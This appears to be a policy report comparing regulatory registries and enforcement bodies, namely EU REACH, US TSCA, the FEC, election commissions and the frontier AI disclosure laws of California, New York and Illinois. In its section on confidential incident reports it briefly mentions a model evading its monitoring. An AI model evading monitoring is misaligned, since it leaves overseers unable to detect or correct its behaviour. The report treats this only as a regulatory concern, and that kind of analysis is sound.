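Researchers at Germany's BfR and Environment Agency later measured what this kind of check lets through. They examined more than 3,800 dossiers that had passed the completeness check, all for substances that companies made or imported in quantities of at least 100 tonnes a year. They assessed each dossier by endpoint, which is a property that a test measures, such as whether the substance causes mutations.

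*REACH Compliance*, published by Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), reports that only one dossier met the requirements for every endpoint in the first screening, which covered substances above 1,000 tonnes. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion on 42% of the dossiers, and the rest failed on at least one endpoint. Two common reasons, which a check for blank fields would have missed, were that the laboratory had tested a different material from the one registered and that the study hadn't followed the proper guidelines.

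Many of the undecided dossiers used surrogate data, in which a company argues that a similar substance has already been tested, or gave reasons for skipping a test. Such arguments can be sound, but someone with the right training has to assess them. After a closer check, the researchers classed 31% of substances above 1,000 tonnes as compliant and 32% as non-compliant, the Food Packaging Forum reported. For substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, the German Environment Agency (2020) counted individual endpoints rather than whole dossiers, and found that on average 24% were non-compliant and another 31% undecided. These were researchers' judgements, not legal rulings. They suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of filings were seriously deficient and many more were in doubt, while the register rejects about 1% of the filings it receives.

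### From a filed dossier to a ban

After registration, officials can take four steps, each of which requires them to answer a harder question. The table shows how many cases completed each stage in 2025, according to ECHA's annual report.

| Step | What officials decide | Output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Whether the dossier contains everything required | 13,600 acceptances, 151 refusals |
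| Compliance check | Whether the information meets the legal requirements | 190 checks |
| Substance evaluation | Whether a suspected danger is real | Conclusions on 14 substances |
| Authorisation | Whether a company may go on using a substance of very high concern | Committee opinions on 40 uses |
| Restriction | Whether the EU should ban or limit a substance | No committee opinions |

In a compliance check, ECHA's scientists read the dossier and may demand missing studies. They have up to 12 months to draft a decision, and the company and the EU's member states can comment on it. The law at first required ECHA to check only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum to 20%, and the member states agreed unanimously. ECHA later announced that it had checked about 21% of full registrations by the end of 2023.

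ECHA mostly works from the companies' own test reports. In 2025 it asked for audits of just 12 of the underlying studies, 11 of which it had picked at random. It can't fine anyone, so if a company ignores a decision, ECHA refers the case to the national enforcement authority. The company can usually keep selling in the meantime. The "no data, no market" rule is therefore applied much more loosely to companies that file poor data than to those that file nothing.

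National authorities carry out substance evaluations, in which they can demand information beyond the standard tests. They reached conclusions on 14 substances in 2025, fewer than the 25 expected. ECHA attributes the lower number to fewer cases still being open.

The last two steps differ in who has to prove what. For authorisation, the EU first places a substance on a public Candidate List, which had 251 entries at the end of 2025. It can then move the substance to a second list, after which nobody may use it beyond a set date without permission. To get permission, a company has to show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

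To restrict a substance, the authorities must show that its risk is unacceptable. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares the case. One committee of scientists then examines the risk, another examines the costs and benefits, and the Commission and member states decide. Sales continue during this process. ECHA proposed restricting microplastics in January 2019, and the Commission adopted the rule in September 2023. A restriction on firefighting foams that contain PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting chemicals, took from January 2022 to October 2025. Five countries proposed a much broader restriction on PFAS in January 2023, and the committees were still working on it at the end of 2025, although the law gives them about a year. ECHA concedes in its annual report that the committees' workloads "increasingly exceed sustainable levels".

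The later steps still depend on the register. ECHA screened 119 substances whose registrations newly passed 100 tonnes a year in 2024, and found that 18 might need an official hazard classification or a restriction. Nobody could have drawn up that list without the filings. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (July 2026) reported that the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages.

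The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 to improve the quality of dossiers and simplify authorisation and restriction. Its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version written in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) explains that the Commission will instead amend the regulation's technical annexes, which it can do without the Parliament. It could still ask for more data on low-tonnage substances that way, but it now looks unable to require registration of polymers, the building blocks of plastics. Industry groups welcomed the decision. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 93 meetings between industry and members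 of the Commission and 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

Some companies avoid the whole system. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers, describes 2,603 inspections across 29 countries that focused largely on imports. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. A rule that allows a substance to be sold only once it is registered has to be enforced at the border, and parcels sent directly to online shoppers have made that harder.

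### The asbestos ruling and the burden of proof

American law started from the opposite presumption. After Congress passed TSCA in 1976, the EPA compiled an inventory of about 62,000 chemicals already on the market, and their makers could go on selling them without showing that they were safe. To make a chemical that wasn't on the inventory, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance. It submitted whatever safety data it had but didn't have to run tests, and if the agency took no action within 90 days, the company could start production.

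The EPA could demand tests on an existing chemical, but it usually had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without the tests. To ban a chemical, it had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and choose the "least burdensome" remedy.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how much proof a ban required. The agency spent ten years building its case and in 1989 ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the calculation method, and cost between $450 million and $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

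The judges objected that the EPA had mainly compared a ban on asbestos with doing nothing. They said it should have worked out the costs and benefits of milder options, such as warning labels, and shown that none was adequate. They also faulted it for paying too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, since worse brakes could cause fatal crashes. The judges did not find that asbestos was safe, and their objections were reasonable. But the agency now had to answer them for every product and every alternative, while a manufacturer only had to find a gap in the analysis.

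Over the next 25 years the EPA didn't use this power to ban any other existing chemical. It had failed with asbestos, whose dangers doctors had documented for decades, so it had little hope of banning a substance that scientists had barely studied. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever carries it then loses by default. The EPA didn't ban the last type of asbestos in use in the United States until March 2024, when it acted under a reformed law.

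Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 plan for a national AI registry resembled the first step of REACH, since it would have barred companies from deploying a model they hadn't registered. A law that lets companies deploy any model until an official proves it dangerous would put that official in the EPA's position in 1991, but with weaker science about the risks.

### A finding on every new chemical

In June 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and changed the rules for new chemicals. Until then the EPA had made a formal finding on about 20% of new chemicals and dropped the rest from review, which allowed them onto the market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Now it must make a finding on every new chemical before production can start. The EPA estimates that this increased its workload about fivefold.

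The EPA rarely blocks a chemical. Between June 2016 and April 2025 it completed 2,267 reviews. It cleared 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions, and companies withdrew 466. It blocked the other 23, but a court later threw out nine of those decisions. The reform therefore has most of its effect through the restrictions the EPA attaches, and perhaps through the withdrawals, though companies may also withdraw chemicals for commercial reasons.

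The results also depend heavily on who runs the agency. Of the chemicals the EPA finished reviewing in fiscal year 2018, it cleared 16% without restrictions. That share rose to 66% in 2019 and was down to 14% by 2023, although Congress hadn't changed the law. Officials in the first Trump administration had started clearing chemicals based on their intended uses and dealing with other possible uses in separate rules. President Biden's appointees abandoned that policy in 2021. The chemicals also differed from year to year, but hardly enough to explain such a large swing. A completeness check leaves officials much less room for such changes.

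The EPA is also slow. It has 90 days to review a new chemical, or 180 with an extension. In January 2026 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby, counted 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 more than a year. Some of the delay comes from the companies. For 136 of the 427 notices open in April 2025, the EPA was waiting for information or a signature from the company. Including exemption applications, the EPA had 564 cases open that month. The backlog was 584 in January 2026 and 571 in June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

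A company with a new chemical used to benefit from delay, because it could start production if the EPA hadn't acted in time. Since 2016 it has had to wait for the agency's decision, so it has a reason to complain about the pace and to accept restrictions it might otherwise fight. The public also loses from delay when the new chemical is safer than the one it would replace. Delay still benefits the seller of an existing chemical, as it does during the restriction process under REACH.

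TSCA requires companies to tell the EPA promptly if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. Nobody outside the agency waits for an answer to these warnings. The EPA's website published the non-confidential ones automatically, but staff were supposed to read every warning and pass it to the right office. They fell behind, and the backlog grew for four years until the agency formed a special team. The EPA reports that the team worked through more than 3,000 warnings. About 65 people across the agency now get an alert when a relevant warning arrives.

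## Election commissions: publishing money, punishing conduct and leaving speech alone

The EPA's clearance rate for new chemicals swung widely between administrations while the law stayed the same. This problem is worse for election regulators, because they oversee the politicians who appoint them and write their rules. Election bodies publish who gave money to whom, judge whether campaigns broke the rules, and in a few places judge whether campaigns told the truth. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) in the United States publishes reliably but punishes only when members of both parties agree. Ohio's commission ruled on whether campaign statements were true until the courts struck down the law behind those rulings.

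### How a donation becomes public

Suppose a nurse gives $500 to a candidate for Congress. The campaign's treasurer records her name, address, occupation and employer. Because her gifts to the campaign exceed $200 in the election cycle, the treasurer must list them individually in the campaign's next report. The report gives only a combined total for smaller donors.

If the treasurer files electronically, the report appears on the FEC's website within minutes, according to the FEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). A paper report takes up to 48 hours. Staff then code each transaction and add it to a searchable database, where a reporter can look up the nurse, her employer or everyone who gave to the same candidate.

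Analysts also read nearly every report, looking for missing data and apparent violations, such as a donation above the legal limit. They write to the campaign about any problem they find, and the campaign can explain or correct the entry and often avoid a penalty. This review goes further than ECHA's completeness checks, but it takes much less expertise than evaluating a toxicity study, because the donation limit is a number and an analyst can often spot a violation in the filing itself.

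More than 16,000 committees and other filers report to the FEC. They disclosed 502.7 million transactions in the 2024 election cycle, about four times as many as in 2016. Much of the growth came from a gap in the law, which sets no minimum for intermediaries such as online fundraising platforms, so they must itemise every donation they pass on. A donor who splits $10 among 20 candidates therefore produces 20 entries of 50 cents each. The FEC attributes more than 80% of the increase between 2016 and 2020 to intermediaries' reports, and in December 2024 it asked Congress to set a minimum.

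### Why the Supreme Court upheld disclosure

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The same law went beyond disclosure and limited how much donors could give, how much campaigns could spend, how much of their own money candidates could use, and how much outsiders could spend on advertising about a candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the spending limits but upheld the limits on donations and the duty to disclose.

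The judges reasoned that nearly every way of reaching voters costs money, so limiting spending also limits speech. Outsiders could spend only $1,000 a year on a named candidate, and the Court pointed out that this limit would have made it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement in a big-city newspaper. Disclosure does not prevent anyone from speaking, but the judges accepted that it could deter people from giving, for example if they feared their employer's reaction, so they asked what the public gained in return.

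The US Supreme Court found three benefits in making campaigns disclose their donors. Voters learn where a candidate's money comes from, and so whose interests the candidate may favour in office. Publicity discourages corrupt gifts, and officials get the records they need to detect donations over the limit. The Court therefore upheld the register partly because it would help someone else judge whether the law had been broken. It also left room to exempt minor parties that could show a reasonable probability that naming their donors would expose those donors to threats or reprisals. The Socialist Workers Party won such an exemption in 1982. Because the case for disclosure rested so heavily on elections, it may not carry over fully to laws that make AI companies publish information.

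*Buckley* also distinguished between the FEC's regulatory and informational work. Leaders of Congress originally appointed four of the six commissioners (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). The Court held this unconstitutional because the commission made rules and enforced the law, which only properly appointed executive officers may do. Commissioners chosen by Congress could have continued to gather and publish information. In 1976, Congress responded by having the president nominate all six, with the Senate's consent.

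### Four votes out of six

No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and in practice the seats are split evenly between Republicans and Democrats. Most important decisions need four votes, so at least one commissioner has to side with the other party.

Anyone can file a complaint if they swear to it before a notary. Ravel (2017), in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, a report from the office of a Democratic commissioner, sets out what follows:

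1. The FEC's lawyers send the complaint to the accused, who may answer in writing.
2. The lawyers recommend a course of action, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. This is a low standard, and a yes vote only allows an investigation to begin.
3. After investigating, the commissioners vote on whether there is probable cause.
4. The FEC tries to negotiate a settlement, which may include a penalty. If it can't, the commissioners may vote to sue.

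An FEC case needs four commissioners' votes to proceed at each stage, so three can stop it. If an accused campaign refuses to settle, the FEC has to go to court to get a penalty. The FEC handles late and missing reports through a simpler programme, with fines set by a fixed schedule. Commissioners have little to argue about in those cases, because the question is whether a report arrived on time.

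Estimates of how often FEC commissioners deadlock differ, mainly because people count different things. Smith (2019), in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*, reports that in 2018, 59% of the enforcement cases that commissioners discussed in closed session had at least one split vote. Including cases they approved on paper without a meeting lowers the share to 26%, and adding those handled through fixed fines or a programme for settling minor cases lowers it to 15%. The 59% figure exaggerates the problem because a case reaches a meeting only if a commissioner wants to discuss it, and a split vote may concern only the size of a fine. But the many routine cases behind the 15% figure make deadlock look rarer than it is. The FEC later told a House committee that 289 of 451 cases closed between 2019 and 2023 (64%) had included a split vote, but that count also covers only closed-session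 cases.

The trend in deadlocks is clearer than their level. Ravel's office applied one method to every year and found that deadlocks rose from 2.9% of substantive votes in cases closed in 2006 to 30% in 2016. Negotiated penalties fell over the same period from more than $5.5 million to about $600,000. Smith, a critic of stricter enforcement, cites a similarly low deadlock rate of 2.8% for 1996 to 2006. The commission had the same even split when ties were rare, so that structure alone can't explain the rise.

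Smith argues that the split does what Congress intended. He quotes a senator who warned at the time that a future president might use the commission to harass opponents, as Nixon's White House had tried to do with other agencies. At the Federal Communications Commission, which has an odd number of seats, 26% of major orders under one chairman passed on 3–2 party-line votes. If the FEC punished candidates that way, the losing side would have good reason to think its opponents had simply outvoted it. Smith adds that a tiebreaking vote would be most dangerous in the most disputed cases. Sean Cooksey, then a Republican commissioner, told Congress in 2023 that the FEC's sole purpose is to regulate political speech, which the Constitution protects (*Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey*).

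Critics reply that the rule also lets three commissioners protect people who broke the law. Joseph Morelle, the top Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FEC, said the agency's career lawyers had found reason to believe there was a violation in 26 of 56 matters involving Donald Trump. Republican commissioners voted down all 26, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). But Ravel and Trevor Potter, a Republican former commissioner, wrote that Republican commissioners "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody, Democrat or Republican", the Investigative Reporting Workshop reported.

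If Ravel and Potter are right, the safeguard has a flaw that its designers didn't plan for. It usefully prevents one party from prosecuting the other, but it enforces the law only while both parties broadly accept that law. A bloc that dislikes the law can suspend enforcement for everyone. Adding a seventh commissioner would remove this veto but bring back the danger that Smith describes.

The deadlocks also damage the register. Ravel describes five complaints about donors who had allegedly given millions to political groups through limited liability companies, so that the public filings named the companies instead of the donors. One donor openly admitted that he had set up a company to conceal his identity. The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe a violation had occurred in four of the five matters, but three commissioners blocked the recommendations. The register continued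 to publish company names promptly and accurately, but voters could not learn from them who had paid.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

In 2025 the commission lost the four-member quorum it needs for most decisions. Cooksey resigned in January to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who disputed his right to remove her. When another Republican left at the end of April, only three commissioners remained. A fourth departure in October left two commissioners, both Democrats.

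The FEC kept publishing campaign finance reports while it was missing commissioners, and candidates still had to file them. *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (April 2026), by one of the two remaining commissioners, lists what the staff were still doing: reviewing reports, answering filers' questions, accepting complaints and drafting recommendations on them. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the FEC coded and entered 88% of reports within 30 days, well above its target of 65% but down from 99% the year before. Staff losses are a likelier cause of the drop than the missing commissioners. The agency had 250 employees at the start of 2026, its lowest number since 1990.

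Enforcement largely stopped. The commissioners couldn't open investigations, approve settlements or fines, complete audits, make rules or answer campaigns' formal questions about the law. In April 2026 the agency told a federal court that it had no authority to contest a lawsuit over one of its cases (FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum*, 2026). The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes, but most campaign finance cases are civil.

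Under the FEC's internal rules, a majority made up of only one party can't approve a motion, so the two Democrats couldn't even adopt a budget request. The staff sent Congress a document labelled "draft" instead.

By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were pending, and roughly a third were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. The register had recorded what campaigns reported through most of the 2026 midterm elections, but the delay in enforcement helped those who had broken the rules, some of whom may never face a decision.

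The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December 2026, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them. Their confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party, so every major decision would have to be unanimous. Trump had named them in February, nine months after the quorum lapsed. By leaving seats empty, he and the Senate had suspended civil enforcement of campaign finance law without changing the law.

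An AI registry with competent staff and a working website could keep operating through a similar lapse, but an adjudicator whose members must be politically appointed might not, unless the law said who makes decisions while seats are vacant.

### Ohio's rulings on truth

Ohio gave its elections commission a job the FEC doesn't have, which was to rule on whether a candidate's attack on an opponent was true. State law made it a crime to try to affect an election by publishing a false statement about a candidate, knowing that it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. Anyone with personal knowledge could file a complaint. A panel of commissioners quickly decided whether there was probable cause, and the full commission could then hold a hearing and refer a violation to a prosecutor. A first conviction carried up to six months in prison.

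In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". He had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The group argued that the Act let federal subsidies go to insurance plans that covered abortion. Driehaus replied that the law and an accompanying presidential order kept federal money away from abortions. The commission therefore had to interpret a long and disputed statute to decide whether the slogan was a lie.

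After Driehaus's lawyer threatened the billboard company with legal action, it refused to put up the group's advertisement. Driehaus also complained to the commission, where a panel found probable cause by two votes to one. The commission never made a final ruling, because Driehaus withdrew his complaint after losing the election. By then the group had lost its billboard and spent part of the campaign dealing with lawyers.

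The group challenged the law in federal court, but lower courts dismissed the case because nobody was prosecuting the group any longer. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the group had standing, meaning a real enough stake to sue, but didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. The Court found a credible threat of enforcement because the group intended to make similar claims about other politicians, a panel had already found that one such claim was probably false, and political opponents could easily file another complaint. It also considered the burden of the complaint itself, which can force a campaign to divert time and money to its defence shortly before an election, even if it eventually wins.

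The case went back to the lower courts, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck the law down. The court accepted that Ohio had a strong interest in fair elections but found the law poorly suited to protecting them. The commission's final decision might come after the vote, too late to correct the falsehood, while a preliminary finding just before the vote could hurt an innocent candidate. The commission could not screen out frivolous complaints before they caused trouble. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and reached companies that merely carried someone else's message, such as the owner of the billboard.

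Ohio could have fixed some of these faults by adding a screening step or exempting billboard companies. But other courts struck down comparable laws in Minnesota in 2014 and Massachusetts in 2015, and the underlying difficulty is hard to fix through better drafting. A body that rules on whether political claims are true has to act quickly to be useful, but quick rulings on disputed claims are easy to get wrong and easy for opponents to exploit. *Buckley* had upheld the disclosure of money 40 years earlier, in a case that also challenged nearly every other part of the law.

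California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk also requires someone to judge what is true. But the statements it covers are more like a company's claims about its product than campaign slogans, and courts usually protect product claims less than campaign speech.

### Britain: fines for conduct, no rulings on claims

The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission combines publication and enforcement. It registers political parties, publishes their donations, loans and spending, investigates suspected breaches of the finance rules, and can fine offenders without going to court. Before imposing a fine, it must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that an offence was committed, and anyone it fines can appeal to a court.

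The 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows the limits of the UK Electoral Commission's powers. The commission found that Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving, had exceeded its £7 million spending limit by almost £450,000 through undeclared joint work with another group. In 2018 it fined Vote Leave £61,000 for several offences. Vote Leave's best-known message, a slogan on the side of a bus, implied that leaving would free £350 million a week for the health service. The head of the official statistics regulator publicly criticised that figure as misleading, but the Electoral Commission had no power to rule on it.

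British law punishes one narrow kind of campaign falsehood, a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but judges decide those cases. In 2010 a special election court removed Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament, because he had made false claims about his Liberal Democrat opponent. Courts have rules of evidence, and their judges don't depend on the winning party for their jobs. But a case can take months, and Woolas sat in Parliament for half a year after the election before the court ruled.

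In July 2025 the government proposed raising the commission's maximum fine per offence from £20,000 to £500,000. The Vote Leave case suggests that the £20,000 maximum was small enough for a well-funded campaign to treat as a cost. In February 2026 ministers brought a wider reform of election law to Parliament in the Representation of the People Bill.

The commission stays out of disputes over truth, but fining politicians over spending has still made it enemies. Vote Leave's supporters accused it of bias, and in 2020 the co-chair of the governing Conservative Party said it should be abolished if it didn't reform. Two years later, despite written objections from nearly all the commissioners, Parliament let ministers issue a statement of priorities that the commission must take into account.

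### India: stronger powers and a fight over who appoints

India's Election Commission both runs and polices elections. The constitution gives it "superintendence, direction and control" of national and state elections, in which close to a billion people are registered to vote. During an election it can transfer police chiefs and civil servants, order a new vote at a polling station, and temporarily ban politicians from campaigning.

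Many of the Election Commission of India's rulings apply the Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules that political parties agreed to but parliament has not enacted. The code covers speech as well as conduct, telling parties not to appeal to caste or religious feeling for votes and to avoid criticism based on unverified allegations or distortion. During the 2019 election the commission barred several prominent politicians, including a chief minister from the governing BJP, from campaigning for two or three days because of their speeches. It also cleared Prime Minister Narendra Modi of a series of complaints. One of the three commissioners, Ashok Lavasa, disagreed with some of those decisions, but the commission didn't publish his dissents, so the public knew the outcomes but couldn't compare the commissioners' reasons.

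Because these three people hold so much power, their appointment became a constitutional dispute. The government had long chosen them by itself. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court ordered that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should recommend candidates until Parliament passed a law. Parliament passed one that December which replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister chosen by the prime minister, so the government again controls the selection, with two of the panel's three votes.

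The argument over neutrality grew in 2025, when the commission revised the electoral roll in the state of Bihar and left about 6.5 million names off the draft. It said these people had died, moved away or registered twice. Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, accused it of helping the BJP steal votes, which the commission denied. In August the Supreme Court issued an interim order without first deciding whether the deletions were right. It told the commission to publish the missing names, with the reason for each, so that voters could check them.

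## What frontier AI developers file in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to publish or file safety documents. None of these states has created a body that decides whether a model is safe enough to release. State officials collect some of the documents, and a judge reviews them only if the attorney general sues the developer.

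California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the parts of SB 1047 that legislators left out of SB 53, including yearly independent audits, a mandatory shutdown switch, safety duties that began before training, and fines that rose with the cost of computing.

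New York narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so someone would have had to judge how much risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The resulting amendments of March 2026 removed the ban. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they also brought the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

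Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but developers don't need an outside audit until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The text the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the same dates and penalties as the firm's summary of the signed act. Much of its wording comes from California's law.

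### Where each document goes

| Document | Who receives it | Must an official read it? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No state office; the developer puts it on its website | No | The text, minus redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | No state office; the developer puts it on its website | No | The text, minus redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | A state office | Yes | Combined, anonymous figures in a yearly report |
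| Summary of risk from internal use | A state office | No | Nothing |
| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | A state office | No | A list of the developers that have filed |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | A state office and the attorney general | No | A summary and a redacted copy |

Frontier AI developers file with the Office of Emergency Services in California and with the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. In New York, they file with the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which has a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

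Only large developers have to write a framework. It must cover ten topics, including the test results that would signal a catastrophic risk, the use of outside testers, the risk from internal use, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model). The developer must review the framework every year, but no California official has to read it or check that it covers all ten topics. In New York, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets DIGIT consider a regulation requiring developers to submit their frameworks. California's emergency office has no comparable general power to make rules.

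Frontier developers publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in the system card, the technical description that companies often publish with a new model. Illinois asks for the summaries in a machine-readable format to make the claims easier to verify.

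The developer decides what to redact in these published documents. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator, though not an ordinary reader, could later check whether the developer redacted honestly.

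### Reports that the public can't read

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act on incidents, allows 72 hours. That period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its official conclusion. Illinois uses the same 72-hour limit and "reasonable belief" test. In all three states, a developer must notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

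Officials must review each report from a developer, but can choose whether to review reports that members of the public submit through the same channel. None of the laws explains what a review involves, so an official who reads a report and files it away seems to have complied. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency had a similar duty to read every warning about a dangerous chemical, but they let thousands pile up.

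The states differ more in what happens next. California's emergency office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but the law doesn't require it to tell the attorney general. New York's DIGIT must consider telling its attorney general. In Illinois, developers must send the report to both the attorney general and the emergency agency, and both must review it. The Illinois attorney general, the only official there who can sue, therefore doesn't have to wait for a referral.

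The summaries of risk from internal use get less attention from officials, and no official in any of the three states has to read them. Large developers submit them every three months, or on some other "reasonable" schedule. In California the developer chooses that schedule and informs the office, while in New York and Illinois the office must agree to it. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that carries out few assessments has little to send.

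Journalists cannot obtain these files either, because all three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption still applies when DIGIT shares a report with another agency. California also exempts reports from employees. Its legislature reasoned that these files might contain details that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This concern is serious, because a report on how a model evaded its monitoring could help someone make another model do the same.

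Keeping incident reports secret also prevents the public checking that worked best on clinical trials. DeVito and colleagues could count thousands of missing results because every entry in ClinicalTrials.gov was public. Nobody outside the state offices can count missing incident reports or compare a report with what a company told the press. The public gets a yearly summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep a company anonymous.

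California might stop receiving incident reports. Its emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers that follow the federal rule then satisfy the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require them to report to California. New York copied this provision but also requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it.

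### New York's list of developers

From January 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026.

The New York form requires no safety information, although the requirement to file it sounds like the EU's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to list its names and addresses, three contacts, and its main owners, but not its models. For a private company, "main owners" means anyone who holds at least 5% now or did in the past five years. A listed company names only holders of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. The developer renews the statement every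 two years, or sooner if something important changes.

DIGIT then publishes the list of companies that have filed, without the contact details. The list will be short, but outsiders can use it to see which companies the law covers, which they can't otherwise determine with confidence. A company that registers accepts that it is a large frontier developer, so anyone can then look for its framework and complain if there isn't one.

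A developer that doesn't file, or files false information and fails to correct it, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. DIGIT can impose this penalty itself after giving notice and holding a hearing, so it is an adjudicator within this narrow area. Its staff would need little knowledge of AI to rule on these cases because the facts are simple. Developers also fund DIGIT's running costs, and it can collect any share they haven't paid.

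For anything more serious, the attorney general has to go to court. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, doesn't report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Illinois has the same maximums, and California's is $1 million per violation. On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to bring such cases and named a former special counsel, Cristy Phillips, to lead it, though the unit was still hiring staff.

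All three penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model, such as a well-funded start-up with modest sales, must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

### An auditor in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Every year from 2028, large developers must pay an outside firm to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements.

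Under the Senate's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

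The auditor's report states whether the developer substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. If they ask to see the report itself, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions, so the officials who would have to act on the findings may see less than the auditor can.

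An audit would probably have exposed the missing tests at Larkfield, the invented developer, because the auditor would ask for the records and find none. But the auditor visits only once a year, so this might happen months after staff had started using the model. The auditor also works for a client that can choose a different firm next time, even if this year's fee is guaranteed.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, but the act does not require the auditor to assess the quality of the framework itself.

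### How a company's promise becomes a rule

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so each promise in it works like a regulation that applies only to that developer. If Larkfield writes that it will test every new model for hacking ability before letting its staff use it, Larkfield must run those tests first.

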